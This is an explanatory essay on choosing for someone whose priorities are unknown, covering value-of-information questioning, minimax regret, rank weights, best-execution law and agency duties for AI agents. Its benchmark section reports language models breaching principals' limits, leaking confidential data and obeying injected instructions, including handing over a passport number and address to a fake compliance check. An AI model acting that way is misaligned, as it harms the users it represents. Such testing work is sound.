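Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this calculation. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and drafts a few candidate questions. It predicts how a user with each possible aim would answer, then estimates how its choice would change. If the benefit of the best question outweighs the burden of asking it, the model asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts. Because the method evaluates questions one at a time, it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

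The researchers used four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, for 10 points, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients
- choosing one of three flights for a user after seeing five of the user's earlier choices, with flights adapted from Lin and colleagues' data
- shopping online after the researchers had deleted details from the request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt"

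They compared the method with four simpler rules: never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to ask, or keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and compared their method with the best one. This favored those two rules, because an agent in use would not know the best setting beforehand.

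The flight task is closest to the aunt's errand. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method earned an average reward of 0.36 after about 1.5 questions. A fixed rule of asking everybody four questions earned the same reward. The best confidence threshold earned 0.24 with 2.8 questions, and never asking earned 0.17. Most of the method's advantage over the fixed rule came from not asking when another question would not help.

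Two games from the paper show why confidence is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. In a diagnosis game, the threshold rule stopped after nine questions, 90% confident and wrong, while the value-of-information method asked thirteen and found the right disease. In an animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions at only 55% confidence, while the threshold rule asked seventeen. Both correctly guessed an alpaca. A wrong diagnosis loses ten times as many points as a wrong animal, and a confidence threshold does not reflect that difference.

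The method did less well when questions had a high cost. The researchers varied the cost per question on the combined animal and disease games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method beat its best rival by 0.34, 0.84 and 1.36 points at costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, but lost by 0.90 at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0. With accurate beliefs, an agent that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost cannot do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

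They report that the method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 settings. Their tables include some narrow losses besides the two at high cost. On the combined games with GPT-4.1, for example, a fixed allowance of up to 20 questions scored 14.40 and the method scored 14.14. This is still a good result for a method that needs no tuning, but it does need a cost per question, and the researchers chose those costs without measuring how much an interruption burdens a real person.

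### A first guess from a language model

A new agent needs a prior before it can work out which question is worth asking, but it has no past choices to base one on. Companies usually build a prior from other customers' choices, but a new service has no customers yet. Arcanjo and colleagues use a language model's estimates instead. In a task about travel in Switzerland, the model receives a short profile, such as a commuter aged 39 to 54 who normally travels second class, and estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour. The researchers convert this figure into weights for a choice model, put a fixed spread around them to form the prior, and update it with Bayes' rule as the person makes real choices.

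They tested this on seven sets of choices about Swiss travel, London trips, cars in the US and in China, electric cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 people held out from each. Before it had data on any of a person's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior did. The largest gain was on the London trips, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%. That gain slightly overstates the improvement, because the uninformed prior did worse there than the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four ways to travel.

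Arcanjo and colleagues calculated how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model's guesses. The number was roughly 6 to 40 when they scored predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. When they counted correct predictions instead, it was at most about six in every dataset except beer, where it was about 65. On the London trips, electric cars and beer, the method was no longer more accurate than the uninformed prior once each person had made a single choice.

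Most of the benefit came from what the model knew about the task, and the personal profiles usually added little. For the American car buyers, accuracy was 56.5% without the profile and 52.3% with it. An AI system that used this method for the aunt would mostly be guessing what people in general want from a laptop repair. That is a reasonable place to start, but the guess would depend little on her own preferences.

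The model also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each estimate. In tests on the Swiss data, they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before new choices updated the prior as quickly as they updated one with the fixed spread. Asking the model eight times and using the variation among its answers also gave a spread that was too narrow.

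Such overconfidence would make an agent ask too little. Suppose the nephew's assistant estimates that the aunt's cost weight is between 0.45 and 0.55. That whole range is above 3/8, so the assistant would calculate no benefit from asking her about A and C and would send the laptop to A. A range 16 times as wide would cover every possible weight, and asking her would then be worthwhile. The tests used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, and a larger one might judge its own uncertainty better.

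### Objections to asking

People get tired of questions. In Dong and colleagues' shopping task, at the higher penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 when it asked nothing and 0.43 when it always asked four questions. The value-of-information rule is meant to prevent such over-asking, because the agent stops when the next question's expected benefit doesn't exceed its penalty. In the errand, the agent has nothing more to ask after one clear answer about A and C. An agent following the rule may even ask too few questions, because the rule counts only the benefit to the present errand, and the aunt's answer could also help with the next one. But Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, which is probably wrong for a tired person, though their framework would allow a rising penalty. They also want users to be able to decline a question and have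 the agent proceed anyway.

The question may also steer the answer. The nephew could do this deliberately ("You'd want the reliable one, wouldn't you?") or by accident, through the figures he mentions. Baron asked 53 people how much they would pay, or how far they would travel, when buying a CD player or a television. They would pay about $16 to save an hour's travel when buying a $90 CD player, and about $29 when buying a $270 television. If the nephew mentions the price of a new laptop just before he asks his aunt what a day is worth to her, she may well give a higher figure.

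He can reduce this effect by suggesting fewer figures. Baron and Greene, in a 1996 study that Baron describes, asked people to name two amounts, such as a tax rise and a loss of parkland, that would matter equally to them. Their answers took better account of quantity than answers to questions that fixed one of the amounts. The nephew could ask his aunt to name a sum of money and a number of days that she would mind equally. He can also ask in two ways, show her any disagreement and let her resolve it. Keeney and Raiffa recommend such checks because people are usually surer of some answers than of others, and can revise the vaguer ones without giving up anything they feel strongly about. Participants in a health study by Baron and colleagues raised no serious objection to correcting their answers, and different measures agreed better afterwards. Agreement is weaker evidence of what people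 want if they have no settled weights and make them up to suit the question.

Answers about imaginary cases may also be a poor guide to real ones. Baron cites a survey in which people said they would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced their risk of injury three times as much. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence on learning preferences, since six of Arcanjo and colleagues' seven datasets record survey choices and only the London one records real trips. But the nephew can ask about a real case, because he has quotes from A and C and his aunt will pay the bill. He can also compare her answer with her past choices. If she now says that a day matters more to her than £10, although she once took A over B, he should ask what has changed.

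Even so, she could answer wrongly. If she names the wrong repairer with probability e, whatever her weights, following her answer gains an average of (9 − 50e)/32 points over choosing A. At an error rate of 10%, the gain falls from 0.28 points to 0.125. Above 18%, he would do better to choose A without asking. This calculation is rather pessimistic, because it treats her as equally likely to be wrong when one repairer is far better for her and when the two are nearly equal. People probably make most of their mistakes in close cases, where the wrong choice loses few points.

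## Choosing without settling the priorities

Suppose the aunt is on a long flight and the nephew has to book a repairer before she lands. He can't ask her, and this time he has no record of her past choices. He still needs a choice he can defend to her, but he may not need to know her exact weights to make it. C is best for her whenever neither cost nor speed has a weight above 3/8, so he could misjudge her weights considerably within that range and still pick the right shop.

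Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that a very partial description of someone's preferences is often enough to find the best option, or one close to it, and that learning the rest may not be worth the effort. They also think it is usually much easier to set limits on what a user might want than to assign a probability to every possibility. An option that is good on average does not help a user for whom it turns out badly. Some clients of automated purchasing systems wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might be missing, even when the odds of missing any were low.

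### Ruling out options

The nephew assumes least when he discards dominated options, as he did with D. He needs to know only that his aunt prefers cheaper, faster and more reliable repairs.

He can sometimes drop a repairer that no other repairer dominates. Suppose a fifth repairer, E, scores 5.5 on cost, 5.5 on speed and 6 on likelihood. The average of A's and B's scores is 6 on every factor, so at least one of them gets 6 points or more whatever the weights. E gets less than 6 unless likelihood has all the weight, in which case C gets 9. E is therefore never the best choice, and he can drop it. This is a little riskier than dropping D, because it assumes that a weighted sum represents his aunt's preferences. If she dislikes extremes, she might prefer E to both A and B, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

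### Limiting the worst case

To choose among A, B and C without giving probabilities to her weights, he can use *minimax regret*. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, define it in two steps. For each option, the agent finds the largest regret it could cause under any weights that are still possible:

maximum regret of an option = the largest value of (utility of the best option − utility of this option), over all possible weights

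The agent then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

With weighted sums, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the set of possible weights, so he needs to check only the corners. When he knows nothing about his aunt, the corners are the three cases in which a single factor has all the weight.

| Option | Regret if only cost counts | If only speed counts | If only likelihood counts | Maximum regret |
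|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

He picks C, which cannot leave her more than 5 points short of her best option.

Now suppose he remembers that she once chose A over B. If she made no mistake, cost has at least as much weight as speed. A corner where cost and speed each have half the weight replaces the speed-only corner. A gets 6 points there and C gets 5. A's maximum regret is now 3, while C's is still 5, so he switches to A. He would also switch if he averaged over her possible weights, but comparing maximum regrets doesn't require probabilities.

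The guaranteed limit on regret is usually much higher than the actual regret. Wang and Boutilier simulated a system that chose among 27 ways of bidding for three goods. The simulated users had random preferences and answered without error. Each question asked whether the user would prefer getting one outcome for sure to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average guaranteed limit fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, but the actual regret was already below 0.1 after five. They saw a similar gap when the system chose among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco.

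An agent can also use regret to decide what to ask about. Boutilier and colleagues compared a method that always halves the largest gap in what the agent knows with one that concentrates on the option the agent currently favours. The first has the better theoretical guarantee, but the second worked much better in their tests. So the nephew, who now favours A, should ask about the trade-offs between A and C, even if he knows less about something else.

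### Ranking the factors or weighting them equally

People may be able to say which factor matters most without being able to say by how much. *Rank-order centroid weights* turn such a ranking into numbers by averaging all the weights that fit it. If there are n factors, the one ranked kth gets:

weight = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three factors, the weights are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) tested three formulas of this kind. All did surprisingly well at finding the best option, and the one that gives these weights was the most accurate.

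Centroid weights would have misled the nephew in the swing-weighting example. His aunt ranked cost first, likelihood second and speed third, and her exact answers favoured C. If he had kept only her ranking, centroid weights would have favoured A by 61.1 points to 54.9. A simpler formula, *rank sum*, gives three factors weights in the ratio 3:2:1 and would have led him to C.

*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight such formulas with a large sample of weights that people gave in real decisions. Another formula, sum reciprocal, matched those weights most closely on average, and rank sum was generally among the next best. Centroid weights do well in simulations, which is to be expected if a simulation treats all weights that fit the ranking as equally probable, because the centroid is their average. But people's weights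 may be less lopsided than the centroid's.

If the nephew doesn't even have a ranking, he can give every factor the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects evidence that this often works well for prediction. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, so higher is better. The last column uses weights fitted to some of the cases and tested on others.

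| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient's diagnosis would be psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and the fitted weights in three of four cases. Dawes explains that people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it, and that moderate errors in the weights barely change the totals. If two factors are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first twice correlates at 0.80 with a total that counts the second twice.

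However, Dawes notes that this seems to hold only if the factors are not negatively correlated. Across the four repairers, cost and speed scores have a correlation of about −0.9. This lowers the correlation between the two totals from 0.80 to about −0.36, so an aunt who gave double weight to cost would tend to rank the repairers in the opposite order from one who gave double weight to speed. This problem is common once an agent has discarded the dominated options, because each remaining option is better than the others in some ways and worse in others. Dawes's studies also had grades or diagnoses to check predictions against, whereas the aunt's own weights determine which repair is best.

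Equal weights can settle a choice even when people disagree about priorities. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a bullet that would be better at stopping someone from firing back, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how the researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, and all sides accepted it. Only eight bullets were undominated, so any weights would have led to one of those eight. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so safety in effect had two thirds of the weight. The nephew would make a similar mistake if he listed "likely to work" and "good workmanship" as separate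 factors.

### Counting the weights that favour each option

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduces *stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis*, which starts from the options and works out which weights would make each one the best. An option's *acceptability index* is the share of possible weights that make it the best.

In the errand, cost has a weight above 3/8 in (5/8)², or 25/64, of all possible weightings, and so does speed. Both weights are above 3/8 in 4/64 of the weightings, and A and B are each best in half of these. A and B are therefore each best in 23/64 of all weightings (36%), and C is best in the remaining 18/64 (28%).

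C therefore has the smallest share, even though it has the highest average utility and the smallest maximum regret. The shares measure how often an option wins, not by how much. Having two very different rivals also lowers C's share. C beats A in 61% of weightings and B in 61%, but in many of those cases the other rival beats C, much as a compromise candidate can lose an election that counts only first choices. *SMAA-2* extends the method to every rank. With D left out, C comes last in only 6% of weightings, while A and B each come last in 47%.

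The method also gives the average weights that favour each option. For A they are about 0.60 on cost, 0.18 on speed and 0.22 on likelihood, and for C they are about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62. The nephew could tell his aunt that A suits someone who cares mainly about money, and C someone who mainly wants the laptop to work. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999) used such descriptions in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns* to compare plans for Helsinki's cargo port when they could not use the decision makers' own preferences.

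The differences between the rules are easiest to see once the nephew knows that his aunt chose A over B, which leaves only A and C. A beats C if the weight on cost is above 3/8, so each rule leads to A if its measure of the middle of the possible cost weights is above 3/8. Minimax regret uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible weights, expected utility uses the mean, and picking the option with the larger acceptability share uses the median. If every weighting that fits her choice is equally probable, all three measures are 1/2, so all three rules lead to A. With other beliefs about the weights, the rules could disagree.

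### Extreme weights and other objections

The midpoint depends entirely on the two most extreme weights, which probably nobody holds. C's maximum regret of 5 arises only if the aunt cares about a single factor and not at all about whether the laptop works afterwards. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that critics often call minimax regret too cautious, but reply that asking a few questions can make the maximum regret very low.

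A few plausible limits on the weights have a similar effect. Suppose the nephew is confident that every factor has a weight of at least 0.2. If he knows nothing else, the maximum regret falls from 8 to 3.2 for A and B, and from 5 to 1.8 for C. If he also knows that she took A over B, the maximum regret is 1.4 for A and 1.8 for C, so he picks A. But his choice depends on exactly where he sets the limits. If he adds that cost has at most half the weight, C's maximum regret falls to 1, and he should pick C. He may find it hard to justify one limit over another, but she would now lose less than two points from a mistake.

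Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which limits do not solve. An option the agent rejects can change which of the others it picks. Suppose he is about to choose A, with a maximum regret of 1.4, over C, with 1.8. He then hears of another repairer, F, who charges £150, takes one day and is certain to succeed. F's maximum regret is 3.2, so he won't choose it. But F would be much better than A if his aunt cares mostly about the likelihood of success, so adding F raises A's maximum regret to 2. C's stays at 1.8, so he switches from A to C, although he has learned nothing about how she compares them.

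The results also depend on the scale he uses. If he rescales the scores on each factor to run from 0 to 100, as in swing weighting, and knows nothing about the weights, C is best in 55% of weightings instead of 28%. After he learns that she took A over B, A's maximum regret is 100 and C's is 62.5, so he stays with C. The repairers' likelihood scores originally ran from 6 to 9, so A could trail C by only 3 points on that factor, but the new scale stretches that gap to 100. If he instead maximised expected utility, treating all weightings as equally probable, his choice would also depend on the scale, and on the new one he would also choose C.

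He can avoid this by working in pounds. Her choice of A over B, at the earlier prices and waits, implies that a day is worth at most £10 to her. Suppose he thinks it is worth at least £5, and that ten percentage points of likelihood are worth between £5 and £20. C could then be up to £40 better for her than A but at most £20 worse, so he should choose C. These limits are still guesses, but she can tell him whether they are sensible.

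### Returning a shortlist

If the nephew can send her one message, he can send a shortlist and let her make the final choice. Wang and Boutilier describe an older approach in which the agent uses what it knows to narrow the options to those that could still be right, often asking more questions until only one is left. To make a shortlist, the agent stops earlier, while several options remain. After the nephew learns that she took A over B, his shortlist would be A and C.

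The best single choice does not always belong on a shortlist. Suppose he knows nothing about her weights and can send her only two names. If he sends A and B and she picks correctly, she ends up at most 3 points short of her best option and averages 7.33 points. If he sends C with either of the others, she could end up 5 points short, and she averages 6.98. C is a safe choice when he has to decide for her, but she has less need of a compromise once she can choose between A and B. C becomes more attractive if he expects her to answer carelessly.

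Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how people use different amounts of control over an AI system. They had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips over nine turns, and the researchers privately assigned each player a value for each colour. Everybody played three games, each with a different kind of help:

- an *Advisor* suggested a move, which the player could accept or change
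- a *Coach* commented on a move after the player had drafted it
- a *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

When the researchers asked people which kind of help they would want if they played again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no help. Those who chose the Advisor often said they liked to stay in control.

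Groups did best with the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Groups without AI averaged 0.537. Access to the Delegate added 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the Coach and 0.006 for the Advisor. The Delegate's effect had a p-value of 0.033, but correcting for three comparisons raised it to 0.10, so the result is suggestive at best. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, although it used the same recruitment criteria, pay rates and game mechanics.

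Zhu and colleagues think that people lost some of the benefit by filtering the AI's advice. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and when they did, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only about 30% of players changed their offer after receiving the Coach's advice. In Advisor games, completed trades that began with the AI's help created more value than trades players proposed alone. But the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to reply, which left players less time to consider its advice, and nobody had told them it played well.

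The experiment gives less reason to prefer delegation when the agent doesn't know what the principal wants. The researchers had fixed what each chip was worth, so a player who overrode a good offer was usually giving up money. But when the aunt overrules her nephew, she may be correcting a mistake about her priorities. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI acts unless the user vetoes the move within a set time. They did not test this, and they warn that users who feel they must check every move would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

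## Judging the agent by its conduct

The aunt may never learn whether her nephew chose the best repairer for her, because that depends on weights she may never have put into numbers. She can find out much more easily whether he compared several quotes, kept to her instructions, took money from a workshop, or left out something she would have wanted to know. A stranger could check most of this from his messages and receipts.

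The law of agency builds on this difference by requiring an agent to take reasonable steps, stay within its authority, and meet duties of loyalty and disclosure. The nephew can know these duties before he starts, and nobody can blame him for bad luck.

Hidden weights also give a disloyal agent an excuse, which is perhaps the best reason to judge conduct directly. Suppose workshop A pays the nephew £10 for every customer he brings. If his aunt could complain only that A was wrong for her, he could answer that he thought she cared mostly about money. A is best under 36% of all possible weightings, so she would struggle to prove him wrong. A ban on commissions protects her whatever her weights are. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites DeMott for the general rule that an agent may not use gaps or ambiguities in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent.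 Kolt adds, from the American Law Institute's commentary, that principals would otherwise have to write much longer instructions.

### Best execution

Brokers face the nephew's problem every day. A client who wants to sell shares rarely tells her broker how she would trade a better price against a quicker or surer sale, and the broker can send the order to many places. In April 2024 the EU had 309 trading venues and 181 "systematic internalisers", which are firms that fill clients' orders from their own account. These counts come from *Technical Standards specifying the criteria for establishing and assessing the effectiveness of…* (2025), a report by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, on how firms plan the handling of clients' orders.

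Article 27 of the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), *Obligation to execute orders on terms most favourable to the client*, requires investment firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for a client. Firms must consider price, costs, speed, the likelihood that the trade will go through and settle, the order's size and nature, and anything else relevant to carrying it out. Because the duty is to take sufficient steps, a firm can comply and still miss a better price on a particular order.

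A client's specific instruction overrides the firm's judgement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which fills in the details of the directive, limits this to the part of the order that the instruction covers. If the aunt told her nephew to have the laptop back by Friday, he would have to obey, but he would still have to choose well among the shops that could meet that deadline. Firms must also warn clients that an instruction may prevent the best result.

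Some firms let clients choose a venue from a list on which the firm has already selected one. The regulator ESMA holds that a client who leaves that selection unchanged has not given an instruction, so the firm remains fully responsible for the choice. Most respondents to its consultation agreed, though one argued that going ahead with the firm's selection is also an instruction. By ESMA's reasoning, if the nephew texts "I'll use A unless you object" and hears nothing, he is still responsible for the choice. Her silence is also poor evidence of her weights, because she may not have read the message.

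Each firm must write an order execution policy that names its venues and the factors behind its choice of them, and must get the client's consent to it. The firm must be able to show a client, if she asks, that it carried out her orders in line with this policy, and to show a regulator, on request, that it complied with all of Article 27. The client can therefore find out whether the firm followed its policy, but the article does not entitle her to proof that no better result was available.

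### Who sets the weights

Article 27 lists factors without weighting them. Article 64 of the Commission's regulation gives firms four criteria for deciding how much each factor counts:

- the characteristics of the client, including whether she is a retail or a professional client
- the characteristics of the order
- the characteristics of the shares or other instruments she is trading
- the characteristics of the venues that could take the order

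A firm can apply these criteria without knowing how a client would trade speed against price, and a regulator can check whether it has applied them. The firm must tell clients how much importance it gives each factor, or how it decides. A client who dislikes the answer can give a specific instruction or use another firm.

For retail clients, who are mostly private individuals, the law sets the weights itself. The best result is the one with the best "total consideration", which is the price combined with every cost the client pays to have the order carried out. Suppose a client is selling 100 shares. One venue pays £10.00 a share and charges a £4 fee, and another pays £9.99 and charges £1. She would receive £996 from the first and £998 from the second, so the second is better despite its lower price. The firm must also count its own commission. If it charged £3 more for using the second venue,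 she would receive £995 there, and the first would be better.

Professional clients have no such default, so the firm weighs the factors by the four criteria. A pension fund selling two million shares might accept a lower price to finish before other traders notice. ESMA says professional clients don't always rely on the firm to protect them. It wants firms to judge this case by case, considering their agreement with the client, the instrument, and whether the client can see market prices and get competing quotes. The law prescribes less for clients who are better able to decide for themselves, and firms owe no duty of best execution at all to "eligible counterparties", a category that includes banks and other investment firms.

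A default based on money alone would work badly for the laptop. It would send every customer to A, at £60, leaving them an average of 1.61 points short of their best option if all weightings were equally probable, compared with 1.28 if the default were C. Retail investors are easier to serve because a share is the same wherever they sell it, and nearly everyone prefers more money for it. Fixing the weights also defines "best" as a sum that a regulator can compare with prices elsewhere at the time.

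### The American rule and two attempts at reform

Most American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces their rules. FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security and trade there, so that the customer gets the most favourable price possible under prevailing conditions. To judge diligence, FINRA looks first at the character of the market (such as price volatility), the size and type of the transaction, and how many markets the broker checked.

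These factors describe the search, whereas the European list describes what a client might want from it. FINRA can focus on the search because its rule already sets a good price as the goal for customers in general. The European rule sets a single goal only for retail clients.

The wording alone doesn't settle whether a regime that requires "reasonable diligence" is more lenient than one that requires "all sufficient steps". The Commission's regulation itself refers in one place to "all reasonable steps". The American rules require more frequent reviews. According to FINRA's *Best Execution*, a guidance page, a firm that does not review execution quality order by order must carry out "regular and rigorous" reviews at least every quarter. European firms must monitor their arrangements regularly but need to review their policies only once a year, or sooner if something important changes.

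The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed its own best-execution rule in December 2022. According to LexBlog's *SEC formally withdraws various proposed rules* (2025), the rule would have required every broker-dealer to have detailed policies and procedures, with additional ones for certain transactions with retail customers. This would have brought American law closer to the European model. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, stating in its notice on *Regulation Best Execution* (2025) that it does not intend to issue a final rule and would start any future attempt with a new proposal.

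In Europe, a 2024 amendment to MiFID II required ESMA to draft criteria for writing and assessing execution policies. Under ESMA's draft, a firm that sends all its orders to one venue would have to explain how that venue gets clients the best result, and keep checking that it does. ESMA sent the draft to the European Commission in April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide whether to adopt it. The draft gives firms 18 months to prepare after it enters into force, so it could not have applied before October 2026.

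### Copy the client, or set a default?

The retail rule gives every private investor the same priorities. An agent could instead try to act on each client's own. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, discusses this choice for attitudes to risk and describes two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that its developer has set or tightly limited.

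In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They have a 50% chance of getting into the first and are certain of a table at the second. If the fashionable restaurant is worth 24 points, the mediocre one 10, and no dinner 0, trying for the fashionable one is worth 12 points on average. Nate takes the chance, but Kate prefers the certain 10. A tool that maximised the average would try for the fashionable restaurant for both of them, while proxies would try for it for Nate and book the mediocre one for Kate.

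Kate is the more typical of the two. Clatterbuck and colleagues report strong evidence that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations, so a tool that cared only about averages would often act against its user's wishes. But a proxy for a reckless user would be reckless too, possibly at other people's expense, and it might be unclear who should answer for the harm. The report compares the two models to lawyers, who have to follow their profession's standards whoever the client is, and personal assistants, who work largely on the client's terms.

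The choice also depends on how well an agent can learn a user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that real behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and that people's general self-descriptions are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. This leaves developers with rather coarse information, so the researchers suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than fitting an agent to each person. European law similarly sorts investors into retail and professional clients.

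The errand shows how much a coarse class can reduce the loss. If the nephew sent customers who care more about cost than speed to A and those who care more about speed to B, the average loss would fall from 1.28 points when everyone goes to C to 0.28. If his sorting mistakes were unrelated to how strongly people felt, he could put up to 37.5% of customers in the wrong group before sending everyone to C became the better choice.

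### Agency law and AI agents

Several legal scholars want to hold AI agents to the duties that human agents owe. Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) counts Kolt's article and Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) among works that argue for designing AI agents as fiduciaries, which must put the principal's interests first.

Kolt illustrates the duties with a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The user does not say which platform to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent would have to reasonably infer what the principal wanted and, in some circumstances, ask. Kolt thinks AI agents will need similar rules of interpretation, because "don't break the law" settles only the easy cases.

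A human agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. This duty is harder to apply to software, because scientists do not yet have a good way to tell what an AI system "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. The rules on *subagents*, whom an agent appoints to help with the job, are easier to apply. An agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach her and must protect her interests. The nephew whose aunt is on a plane could not hand the whole errand to a friend just because he was busy.

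Another difficulty is whether the agent is loyal to its user. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them mostly seek profit, and an agent might use what it learns about a user to target advertising at her or to train new models. Kolt discusses duties to tell users about possible conflicts of interest and to keep their information confidential. He also raises the idea of presuming an agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

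He doubts that the law's usual methods of enforcement will work on software. A human agent has reasons to behave well, such as a share of the profits or the threat of damages. An AI agent does not necessarily care about money, and programming it to care would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. It also often fails through incompetence, which a penalty would not fix. The duties can still serve as a standard for AI agents, but penalties would have to deter the people who build or deploy them.

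### Testing AI agents on their duties

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench tests how well language models keep such duties when they negotiate for someone, for example over a refund, a hospital bill or a used bicycle. It covers five duties:

- *loyalty*: never agree to terms worse than the principal's current limit
- *obedience*: stay within the authority she has given, and ask before going beyond it
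- *confidentiality*: don't reveal her limit, her weaknesses or her sensitive information
- *candour*: make no false factual claims on her behalf
- *diligence*: pursue the available remedies when the other side refuses to move

In each scenario, the model is told the worst deal its principal would accept and how good an offer must be before it can accept without asking her. The other side follows a fixed script. If the model reveals the principal's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and refuses to go higher. In one negotiation over an internet bill, a model asked for a credit of $165 but added that its principal would complain to the regulator if she got less than $145, so she got $145.

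A program checks the record for breaches. A *faithful success* requires the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, and no breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that achieved this in 92% of the test scenarios, so the task is possible. However, the agent benefited from some knowledge of how Liu had generated the scenarios. It gained 70% of the maximum possible for a faithful agent. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the principal's limit and changed nothing else, the agent's gain fell to zero.

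The 17 language models achieved faithful success in 6% to 75% of scenarios. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the principal still got a better deal than her limit required, so a test of the deal alone would have counted them as good results. Models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Some also obeyed instructions that the other side had slipped into its messages. One handed over a client's passport number and home address in response to a fake "compliance check".

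Some of these figures may be worse than users would see in practice. Liu tested open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, turned off extended reasoning or kept it low, and included none of the leading commercial systems. The scripted opponent also exploits disclosures more aggressively than current language models do. More importantly, the benchmark supplies the principal's limits and scores each deal on a single scale. It tests whether a model fulfills its duties when told what the principal wants, but not how it would choose between a cheap repair and a reliable one when it doesn't know the principal's priorities.

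### What a shopper likes and what the agent may buy

Being quite sure that his aunt would like C best doesn't by itself entitle the nephew to spend £110 of her money without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) study the same problem in AI shopping agents in *Preference Is Not Permission*. In their example, an agent finds a discounted pair of shoes with a wide toe for a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow ones. Whether it should buy them without asking also depends on whether the product information settles her worry about fit, whether she can return them, how the price compares with her limit, and whether the purchase is urgent.

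The researchers built 270 such cases about clothes and hotel rooms from real shoppers' histories and reviews. They began with a case in which everything favoured buying and then usually changed one thing at a time. Fifteen people, including two who helped write the paper, put themselves in the shopper's place and chose the most the agent was allowed to do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. Even when everything favoured the purchase, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. This agrees with a survey of 25,590 people that the paper cites, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

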